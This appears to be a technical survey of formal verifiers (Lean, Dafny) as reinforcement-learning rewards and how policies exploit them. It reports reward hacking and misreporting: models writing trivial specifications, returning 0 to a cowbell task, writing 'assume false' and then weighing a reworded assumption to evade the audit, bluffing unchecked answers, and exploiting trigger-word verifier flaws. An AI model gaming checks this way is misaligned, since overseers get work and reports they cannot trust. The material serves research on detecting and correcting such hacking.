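A formal proof can cover every possible input, and a program can check it, so nobody has to trust its author. Proof checking is therefore the strongest kind of reward an external tool can supply. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small trusted core checks each step of a proof. A program verifier such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) or Nagini (for Python) turns a program and its specification into logical conditions, called proof obligations, and passes them to an SMT solver. Both kinds of tool check a response against a formal statement, but they don't check whether that statement describes the intended task.

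### One training step with Lean

The tire company needs at least 26 trips. As a theorem in Lean, this claim looks like this:

```
theorem at_least_26 (x y : ℕ)
    (tires : 10 * x + 6 * y ≥ 200)
    (mix : x ≤ y) :
    x + y ≥ 26 := by
  omega
```

The code before `:=` states the theorem that if two non-negative whole numbers meet two of the company's conditions, the total is at least 26. It leaves out the budget, which does no harm here because a theorem proved without an assumption still holds when that assumption is added. The proof is the single word `omega`. This is a tactic, a command that searches for a proof. Lean's core, the kernel, checks whatever the tactic finds, so a faulty tactic may miss a proof but should not get a false theorem accepted.

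In training, the prompt contains the theorem statement and the policy writes the proof. The verifier joins the proof to the stored statement and runs Lean on the result. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the response proves the given statement and 0 otherwise. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) adds a reward for correct formatting and lets the model read Lean's error messages and revise its proof within the same response. The training update excludes Lean's messages because the policy did not write them.

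Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems. General-purpose models have since overtaken these specialized provers. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave such models a simple loop of Lean tools and feedback, without further training. GPT-5.5 proved 670 of the PutnamBench problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites leaderboard entries showing that several systems have solved all 672 PutnamBench problems.

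### One training step with Dafny

In Dafny, the program, its specification and the hints for the proof share one file. Here is ReLU for a list of whole numbers:

```
method Relu(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures |ys| == |xs|
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==>
    ys[k] == (if xs[k] < 0 then 0 else xs[k])
{
  ys := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |xs| && |ys| == i
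    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==>
      ys[k] == (if xs[k] < 0 then 0 else xs[k])
  {
    ys := ys + [if xs[i] < 0 then 0 else xs[i]];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which state what must hold when the method returns. The `invariant` lines state facts that hold before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny uses the solver to check that the invariants hold at the start, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postconditions once the loop ends. It also checks that `xs[i]` never reads past the end of the list and that the loop stops. The proof covers lists of any length, unlike Alive2's bounded proofs in translation validation.

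A ReLU that returned its input unchanged would fail this check. A correct program without the second invariant would also fail, because the solver could not prove that the loop produces the required result. Program verifiers therefore reject many correct programs, and a policy has to learn to write the proof as well as the code.

To give credit for partial progress, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, count how many obligations a response proves:

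```
score = weighted share of the obligations proved
        + 2  if everything verifies honestly
        − 1  if the response changed the specification
        − 3  if it assumed something it had to prove
```

They count the obligations before training, so a policy cannot raise its share by adding trivial ones. If the two postconditions are the only obligations that count, attempts at ReLU would score as follows:

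| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies with the specification unchanged | 3 |
| Proves the length but not the values | 0.5 |
| Deletes the second postcondition, then verifies | at most 0 |
| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Assumes the result | at most −2 |

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its messages and revise, with its best submission counting. They tested it on 124 held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. Training with their reward raised the share of problems for which the model wrote a verified program from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the share reached 71.0%, or 28 fewer problems. When the model only had to add the proof to a correct program, training with the two rewards led to success rates of 76.7% and 75.2%, a difference of two problems.

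Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where a pass-or-fail reward provides no training signal. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the untrained model solved about two thirds of the problems on both tasks. All these figures are slightly inflated, since the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its held-out score. The skill does carry over to other tools. The model trained with Dafny improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on Verus problems, although that training included no Rust or Verus.

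### Specifications that allow too much

A verifier accepts any program that meets the specification, including programs that nobody would want. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in increasing order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (s: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
{
  s := [];
}
```

An empty list has no elements out of order, so Dafny verifies this program for every input. Some natural additions still leave gaps, as the list 3, 1, 3 shows:

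| Besides being ordered, the output must | Wrong output still allowed |
|---|---|
| meet no other condition | an empty list |
| have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| have the same length and the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| contain each value as often as the input does | none |

The last condition requires the output to be a permutation of the input. In Dafny, this takes one more line, `ensures multiset(s) == multiset(a)`. Now only 1, 3, 3 satisfies the specification, so any program that verifies returns the right list. The program may still be too slow to be useful, because the specification doesn't limit running time.

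Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a training run in which the policy found gaps of this kind. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming tasks with Dafny specifications, with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan read the logged responses to five of these tasks. One specification, for a puzzle about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. Another, for a task about finding the remaining area of a farm, contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

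Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but the cowbell case is more serious because its program is wrong. The farm program returns the right area, so it counts as an error only if the designers wanted the model to work out the formula. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts.

For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149. The held-out reward now peaked at 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Part of that drop came from harder problems, because the filter removed easy tasks along with badly specified ones. In a later run, the model could make up to four attempts at each task and read Dafny's error messages between attempts. Its verified rate in that run reached 31.1%.

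The gap is wider when the policy writes the specification itself. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. With a reward for verification alone, more of the output verified while its quality fell, because the model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones. They then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a stored reference, which Dafny can check as two implications:

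```
reference precondition  ⇒  generated precondition
reference precondition and generated postcondition  ⇒  reference postcondition
```

A precondition states what must hold before the program runs, so the first line prevents the policy from excluding difficult inputs. The second line prevents it from writing a weaker postcondition than the reference. For sorting, "the output is ordered" fails the second line because an empty output satisfies it even when the input is not empty. A contradictory postcondition would pass, because a contradiction implies anything, so the program must also pass verification against the generated specification.

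This reward stopped the fall in quality, though slightly fewer programs were verified. On programs that combine several functions, the 14-billion-parameter model's verified rate rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 14.0% after it. However, the method can only be as strict as its references, most of which came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Statements that say something else

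Most statements for Lean training are translations of ordinary mathematics, and a translation error can make a statement too hard to prove as well as too easy. Without the `mix` assumption, the tire theorem would be false, since 20 planes and no trucks deliver 200 tires. Every proof attempt would fail, and the policy would learn nothing from the theorem. If the translator instead added the budget but dropped a zero, making it $2,200, no plan would meet all the assumptions, and Lean would accept a proof that the company needs a million trips. Such a statement is vacuously true, and a policy can earn its reward by proving that the assumptions contradict each other.

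*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) searched five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems, for errors of this kind. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, Lean could certify the defect, for example by a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. The counts don't give an error rate, because the variants repeat many of the same problems and some warnings are harmless. One problem was vacuous because it assumed that a sequence had no period below a certain length, but zero trivially counts as a period, so the assumption could never hold. Other errors come from Lean's conventions, such as 2 − 3 equalling 0 for natural numbers.

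*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often a translation that Lean accepts as well formed has the wrong meaning. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and 198 of the translations compiled. Two language models judged 131 of those faithful. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed 54 as errors, so at least 27% of the compiling translations were wrong. Most of the agent's gain in compiling statements came from reading Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the statements gained this way failed the check on meaning. An earlier pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that the meaning had drifted in 19% of translations of graduate-level analysis.

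Newer models translate statements much more accurately. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, and a further review classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors. That review didn't cover the accepted statements, but the error rates for older models no longer apply to the best ones. Training sets built with older translators still contain those translators' errors.

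Automatic checks of whether a formal translation preserves the original meaning also make errors. According to *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), proving a translation equivalent to a reference rejects correct statements that differ in form, while testing it through theorems that depend on it can accept wrong ones. A capable prover can also reveal faulty translations. Moalla and colleagues ran theirs on 236 research conjectures marked as open. It settled eight and also disproved several because the formal statement was wrong. For instance, a short disproof showed that the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked an assumption.

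### Assumptions, placeholders and misread results

Even when the theorem is stated well, a response can skip the proof. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, normally causes a warning, not an error, so a script that checks only for errors would reward a response that uses it. A response could also declare the desired result as an axiom and cite it. In Dafny, `assume` tells the solver to take a condition as given, and after `assume false` everything is provable.

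Ma and colleagues give an example of a model doing this during evaluation. The task was to write a program that, given x and y with y greater than x + 2, returns a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists for 4 and 8, so no correct program exists. The model recognized this and wrote `assume false`, and Dafny reported success. Their audit caught the assumption, so the attempt scored −3 instead of 3. In its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

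The audit also compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause. Before training, models failed the audit in 10% to 45% of their DafnyBench submissions, mostly by changing specifications they had been told not to change. After training, the failure rate was close to zero for the 35-billion-parameter model. The comparison is reliable because the correct specification is known. The search for assumptions relies on a list of forbidden commands, so a policy could exploit any command the list omits.

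Designers of Lean-based rewards can use a more general check, the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a finished theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`. It also reveals uses of `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result as proof, which makes the whole compiler part of the trusted core. SafeVerify, the tool that Moalla and colleagues use, compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects placeholders and added axioms.

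These checks matter because the software around the kernel can fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?` could report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with Lean rewards, to this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the same case to argue for kernel-level audits. The evaluation counted the absence of an error as a completed proof, although the kernel never accepted a false one.

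### Paying for a claim without proof

Some answers come without a certificate. For example, a failing test proves a program wrong, but passing tests cannot prove it correct, so rewarding the answer "correct" partly rewards an unsupported claim. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when such a reward teaches a model to bluff, meaning to give the unchecked answer when it is wrong.

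Their main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model receives facts, if-then rules and a goal, and says whether the goal follows. It can support "derivable" with a chain of rules and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow. A checker could require a certificate for both answers. To imitate the situation with code, the reward deliberately pays for "derivable" without one:

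| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Derivable, with a valid proof | 1 |
| Derivable, without a valid proof | b |
| Underivable, with a valid list | r |
| Underivable, with an invalid list | 0 |

When the goal does not follow, the bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is right, which happens with probability p, for an average of pr. One of the starting models had a p of 0.77. If b were 0.5 and r were 0.6, an honest attempt would earn 0.46 on average, less than the bluff.

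In a group of n responses to such a problem, of which k bluff, the expected advantages without division by the standard deviation are

```
bluff:           (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
honest attempt:      k/n   × (pr − b)
```

Training should therefore preserve honesty if pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, which covered Datalog, finding bugs in Python functions, and school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest answers on the problems where bluffing is possible. The models were small, and in most conditions only one or two runs establish each end of the range containing the threshold, so the results support the existence of a threshold more strongly than its exact value.

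Just below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the model improves before it stops making honest attempts. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest answers, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as more of their lists became valid. A control rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four control runs collapsed because improvement brought no extra reward.

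Raising the reward for honest answers also has limits. Early in training, training on problems whose right answer is "derivable" teaches the model to give that answer everywhere, so runs just above the threshold become less honest at first. On code, honesty fell almost to zero before recovering. At a ratio of 3, the models made the opposite error, and the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one code model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

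To remedy this, the researchers give a large reward for honest answers at first and reduce it once the model has improved. On the harder Datalog task, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. Runs that started at that ratio fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended between 20% and 47%.

They also tested whether the collapsed models had lost the ability to distinguish derivable from underivable problems. Before training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate the two. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a random pair of problems correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the activations still contained the distinction even though the answers no longer reflected it.

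When both answers can have certificates, rewarding only certified answers avoids the problem. Datalog runs with b set to zero stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. For code, a program verifier could supply the missing certificate for "correct" if someone has written a specification.

### How much a sound checker settles

Yan and colleagues write that Dafny's verifier may fail to confirm a valid specification but will never accept an invalid one. If the verifier has no bugs, this rules out many kinds of errors. A verified ReLU cannot fail on an untested input, and a proof of the tire theorem cannot contain a wrong step. The strongest objection is that the policy exploits the specification instead, as happened with Tan's cowbell program, where Dafny was not at fault.

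Moving the problem into the specification still makes it easier to manage. Tan's first run made about 200,000 verifier calls on fewer than 900 tasks, so correcting one specification would have improved more than 200 verdicts on average. In competition mathematics, where many people have read the same statements for years, models have little left to exploit once the surrounding script checks axioms and placeholders. Lean provers' results therefore deserve more trust than an equally high score on a set of tests.

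Writing specifications for ordinary software takes far more work. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 beginner-level programs. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from real repairs to Python projects. A reviewer can easily miss a weak clause in a specification that long.

In SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues had a model write two things for each repair: a patch for the real project and a separate Python program, to be verified, that captured the required behavior. After training, 88.1% of the programs verified, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's own tests. The proof applies only to the separate program, so it cannot guarantee that the patch behaves the same way.

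## Why training can increase accepted errors

Each update reinforces both correct responses and accepted errors. Whether the errors become more common depends on how often the policy already produces each kind of response, and on how reinforcing one kind changes the probability of the other through the policy's shared parameters.

### One prompt with three responses

Suppose a policy can give only three responses to the tire problem. The first is the correct formulation. The second leaves out the budget, returns 26 and earns the reward anyway. The third allows fractions of trips, returns 25 and earns nothing. Each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities: c for the correct response, e for the accepted error and n for the rejected response.

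The average reward is the probability of acceptance, c + e. Raising the score of the correct response slightly increases c at the rate c(1 − c) and decreases e at the rate ce, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The net effect on acceptance is c(1 − c) − ce, which equals cn. The same calculation for the other two scores completes the gradient, and exact gradient ascent moves each score at these rates:

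```
score of the correct response      c × n
score of the accepted error        e × n
score of the rejected response    −(c + e) × n
```

A response becomes more probable when its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average for all three responses. Suppose the correct response, the error and the third response have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their scores change at rates of 0.10, 0.15 and −0.25. The weighted average rate is −0.06, so the probability of the correct response grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.10 + 0.06) = 0.032, and that of the error at 0.3 × (0.15 + 0.06) = 0.063.

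| Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Change in correct | Change in errors | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.032 | +0.063 | +0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.0018 | +0.0144 | +0.0126 |

In the first row, both accepted responses become more likely and the rejected one becomes less likely. In the second row, the reward still rises, but the correct response becomes less likely. The rejected response has little probability left to lose, so some of the probability gained by the accepted error comes from the correct response. A policy that starts in the first row reaches this stage by following the gradient. Its share of correct responses peaks at about 28%, when the verifier accepts about 85% of responses, and then declines.

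Training favors the error here only because the error started out more common. In a batch of 100 responses, 30 errors each raise the error's score, while 20 correct responses each raise the correct response's score. If the starting probabilities were swapped, training would favor the correct response and eventually eliminate the error. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens for a single prompt, but not which response training favors.

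### When the hacked share grows

In real policies, billions of responses share the same parameters instead of each having a separate score, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of the others. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for this general case, assuming exact gradient ascent in very small steps and a fixed verifier.

Let C, E and R be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses as groups, and let q be the hacked share. Verifier reward moves the parameters along a weighted average of the two accepted directions, minus the rejected one:

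```
(1 − q) C + q E − R   =   (C − R) + q (E − C)
```

The hacked share grows if this movement favors errors over correct responses, which means that its dot product with E − C is positive:

```
(E − C) · (C − R)   +   q |E − C|²   >   0
     leakage             hack bias
```

Hack bias comes from errors already among the accepted responses. It is never negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows with the hacked share, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors. Leakage measures a side effect of learning the task. It is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses, and negative if they favor correct responses over accepted errors.

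When each response has its own score, as in the three-response example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q. Their sum is positive only if q is above one half, which is why the more common accepted response won. Shared parameters can move that threshold anywhere, even below zero, and then errors can grow from a small minority.

For example, suppose long programs crash more often than short ones, and including the budget constraint tends to make a program longer. Training to avoid crashes then pushes the policy toward shorter programs. This favors leaving out the budget constraint, even if few of the accepted programs did so at first.

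Even when the hacked share grows, correct responses decline only if the shift toward errors removes more of them than rising acceptance adds. In the second row of the table, rising acceptance adds 0.0042 and the shift toward errors removes 0.0060, for a net change of −0.0018.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a simplified learning problem in which the policy picks each response from a fixed list, so that a computer can calculate the gradient exactly. It had eight prompts, with 16 responses of each kind per prompt, and only four trainable parameters. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. The researchers varied the initial hacked share, and they varied leakage by changing the features of the rejected responses:

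| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rise |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | rise, then fall |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | fall throughout |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | rise briefly, then fall |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rise |

Three of the rows start with the same acceptance and the same hacked share but have different outcomes. Measuring the hacked share before training is therefore not enough to predict whether errors will take over. The condition also applies only to the current policy, because the directions change during training. A small neural network that learned its own features showed the same three outcomes for initial hacked shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

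### What the training record cannot show

A training run produces a record of prompts, responses, rewards, probabilities and gradients. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record is guaranteed to detect accepted errors, however long the run lasts.

The proof compares two companies that train on the tire problem with the same text and the label 26. The first wants the $22,000 limit enforced. The second has dropped the limit and wants a formulation without it. Each company's correct formulation is wrong for the other, but the verifier accepts both. With the same random choices, the two runs sample the same responses, assign the same rewards and make the same updates, so they produce the same record. Any program that judges either formulation from this record gives both companies the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

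The same argument applies to removing errors. A correction that uses only the record changes both policies in the same way. If it makes the formulation without the budget less likely, it reduces errors for the first company and correct responses for the second. No such method can guarantee that it will reduce errors without also reducing correct responses.

This rules out a guarantee that covers every intended task, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. A person who reads that the company "has $22,000 to spend" knows that the second interpretation is unlikely. The reward record doesn't contain that knowledge, which links the content of a response to its correctness. Solving the formulation again with a smaller budget would also add information.

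A KL penalty adds no such information, because it restrains movement toward errors and correct responses alike. If training starts at the reference model and the verifier accepts half of its responses, the bound that Moya and colleagues derive limits the change in the probability of errors to √(0.25/β). This limit is 0.5 for β = 1 and about 1.6 for β = 0.1. The second value imposes no constraint, because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

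### Using audits to correct the update

Audits supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use them to estimate h, the direction that increases the probability of accepted errors, and subtract it from the update. However, this can also make the verifier accept fewer responses. They therefore first remove the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of the reward:

```
update = g − λ × (h − (g·h / g·g) × g)
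```

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. The remaining correction has no immediate effect on total acceptance, so any probability it takes from errors goes to correct responses. At the first point of the three-response example, λ = 3 has these effects:

| Update | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | +0.032 | +0.063 | −0.095 |
| With h subtracted | +0.054 | −0.148 | +0.094 |
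| With the projected correction | +0.117 | −0.022 | −0.095 |

Subtracting h directly reduces errors fastest, but nearly two thirds of the lost probability goes to the rejected response. The projected correction reduces errors more slowly and leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged. In this example, errors would still grow if the correction's strength λ were below about 2.2.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, using an artificial task. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. An answer was correct only if all 12 resulting digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and at least one error in the other ten, so copying the hint earned the reward.

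Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. Training then ran for 20 rounds with 16 responses each. These are averages over five runs, measured on 32 test prompts:

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
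| GRPO with correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The uncorrected runs look completely successful if judged by reward alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses instead of all of them reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by only two points. Results were similar with a second starting mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5% under GRPO and reached 98.1% with full audits.

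The audit labels probably mattered more than the projection. Training that subtracted the estimated error direction without projecting it still reached 98.4% correctness with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits. The projection mainly sped up learning. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without.

The experiment made hacking easy because every prompt included a hint with a wrong answer, and the model had already practiced copying it. Accepted errors also outnumbered correct responses from the start, so only the bandits show errors growing from a minority. The audits were always right, but people may make mistakes when they judge long formulations or proofs.

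The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Solver rewards with wrong labels or overly strict tolerances violate this assumption. If the policy then stops giving correct responses that the verifier rejects, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors decrease. The correction is guaranteed to work only if audits cover every error the policy can produce. With partial audits, it still works if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

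### Random errors

Random verifier errors are different because a policy cannot learn to trigger them. Suppose a verifier accepts each correct response with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.4. A correct response earns 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one. All wrong responses earn the same average reward, so the policy can raise its average reward only by being correct more often.

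Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory on this difference, known as Youden's index:

```
J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate
```

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong ones. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong way to respond, the probability w of a wrong response changes under GRPO at the rate

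```
−(J / σ) × w² (1 − w)²      times the learning rate
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. Noise with a positive J therefore affects how quickly the policy learns, but not where it ends up. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

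To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the results were:

| J | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
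| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction near zero fits the theory well. False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J because the formula divides by σ, which is larger for false acceptances. For a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, σ is 0.19 when the verifier makes only false rejections and 0.44 when it makes only false acceptances, so learning is more than twice as fast with false rejections.

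The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged has weaker support. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where longer runs would end. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap persisted even with many more sampled responses per prompt, although this is not the same as training for more steps. When training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, even the theory predicts a lasting gap, because training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and noise weakens the reward.

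Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4.

### Errors tied to particular responses

Solvers, tests and proof checkers make mostly systematic errors, which depend on what the response contains. For example, the tire formulation that leaves out the budget passes every time.

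A positive J then no longer ensures learning. At the second point of the three-response example, the verifier accepts every correct response. Wrong responses have a total probability of 0.7, and the ones it accepts account for 0.6 of that total, so J is 0.14, yet correct responses decline. In the digit task, J was about 0.44 when training began, and correctness fell to 2.2%. Rad and colleagues allow the acceptance rates to change during training and use the current J to determine the direction of learning at each moment. That works only if all wrong responses have the same chance of acceptance. When one kind of wrong response always passes, training can make it more common while J, which averages over all wrong responses, is still positive.

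Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known flaws to an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the exact verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. One flaw made the verifier accept any response that contained a particular word.

The outcome depended on which word earned the reward. When it was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but learning stalled because nearly every response passed and the rewards hardly differed. When it was "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python", and 85.6% with the exact verifier.

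Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using a flaw's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that an exact verifier would have given the responses that trigger the flaw. A negative value means these responses are worse than the policy's average. Common triggers led to collapse when the value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, because the reward for correct answers discouraged them.

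Another test shows that counting a verifier's errors isn't enough to predict its effect on training. One flawed verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and training reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then accepted wrong answers on only one side, which halved the range. The stricter verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, probably because it taught them to guess consistently too high or consistently too low. Similarly, omitting constraints from a solver task can shift the optimal value in only one direction.

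Systematic rejections did less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But if the verifier rejects every response to some type of problem, the policy cannot avoid the rejections and learns nothing from those problems.

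Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier on every tenth step overcame most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, most policies kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning.

A systematic flaw harms training in this way only if the policy finds it and can reliably produce the trigger. In a case Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests for Python problems raised the training reward by about 8 points without lowering accuracy on other tests, and false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. They also note that no theory comparable to Rad and colleagues' covers exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues' condition partly fills this gap, but it describes plain gradient ascent, without GRPO's separate normalization for each prompt.

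### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a designer can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The backward correction makes the reward right on average. In its standard form, this is

```
corrected reward = (reward − false acceptance rate) / J
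```

For the verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 1.2 for acceptance and −0.8 for rejection. A correct response then earns 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, the same as with an exact verifier. In GRPO, the correction has to come after rewards are normalized within each group, because normalization would otherwise cancel it.

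The forward correction needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects correct responses. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejections, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction learned faster and remained stable under heavier noise. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* similarly estimates how often rewards are flipped and uses that estimate to correct the update, which gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

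The backward correction becomes unreliable as J approaches zero. If the verifier accepted 50% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones, the corrected reward would be 6 for an accepted response and −4 for a rejected one, so chance differences within a small group of responses would dominate the update.

Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections also assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels from a model's own mistakes, and it failed even when given the true error rates. Labels from a vote among similar models, like those used to train SIRL, could contain such errors. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false acceptances that a policy can learn to exploit.

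The three-response example suggests how such a test would turn out. At the first point, the verifier accepts every correct response and 37.5% of wrong ones, so the backward correction assigns 1 to acceptance and −0.6 to rejection. The formulations with and without the budget both get 1.

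## Experiments in which models learned to satisfy the verifier

Researchers planted the verifier flaws in the digit and arithmetic tasks. Other training experiments used flaws closer to those of ordinary verifiers, and their results ranged from almost complete exploitation to no measurable harm.

### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark of logical reasoning. The model has to write the shortest rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, as a logic program. The smallest example has two trains:

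```
train0       has car0, which is red, and goes east
train1       has car1, which is blue, and goes west

rule         eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
shortcut     eastbound(train0).  westbound(train1).
```

The rule means that a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut only repeats the direction given for each train, but the usual verifier accepts both answers.

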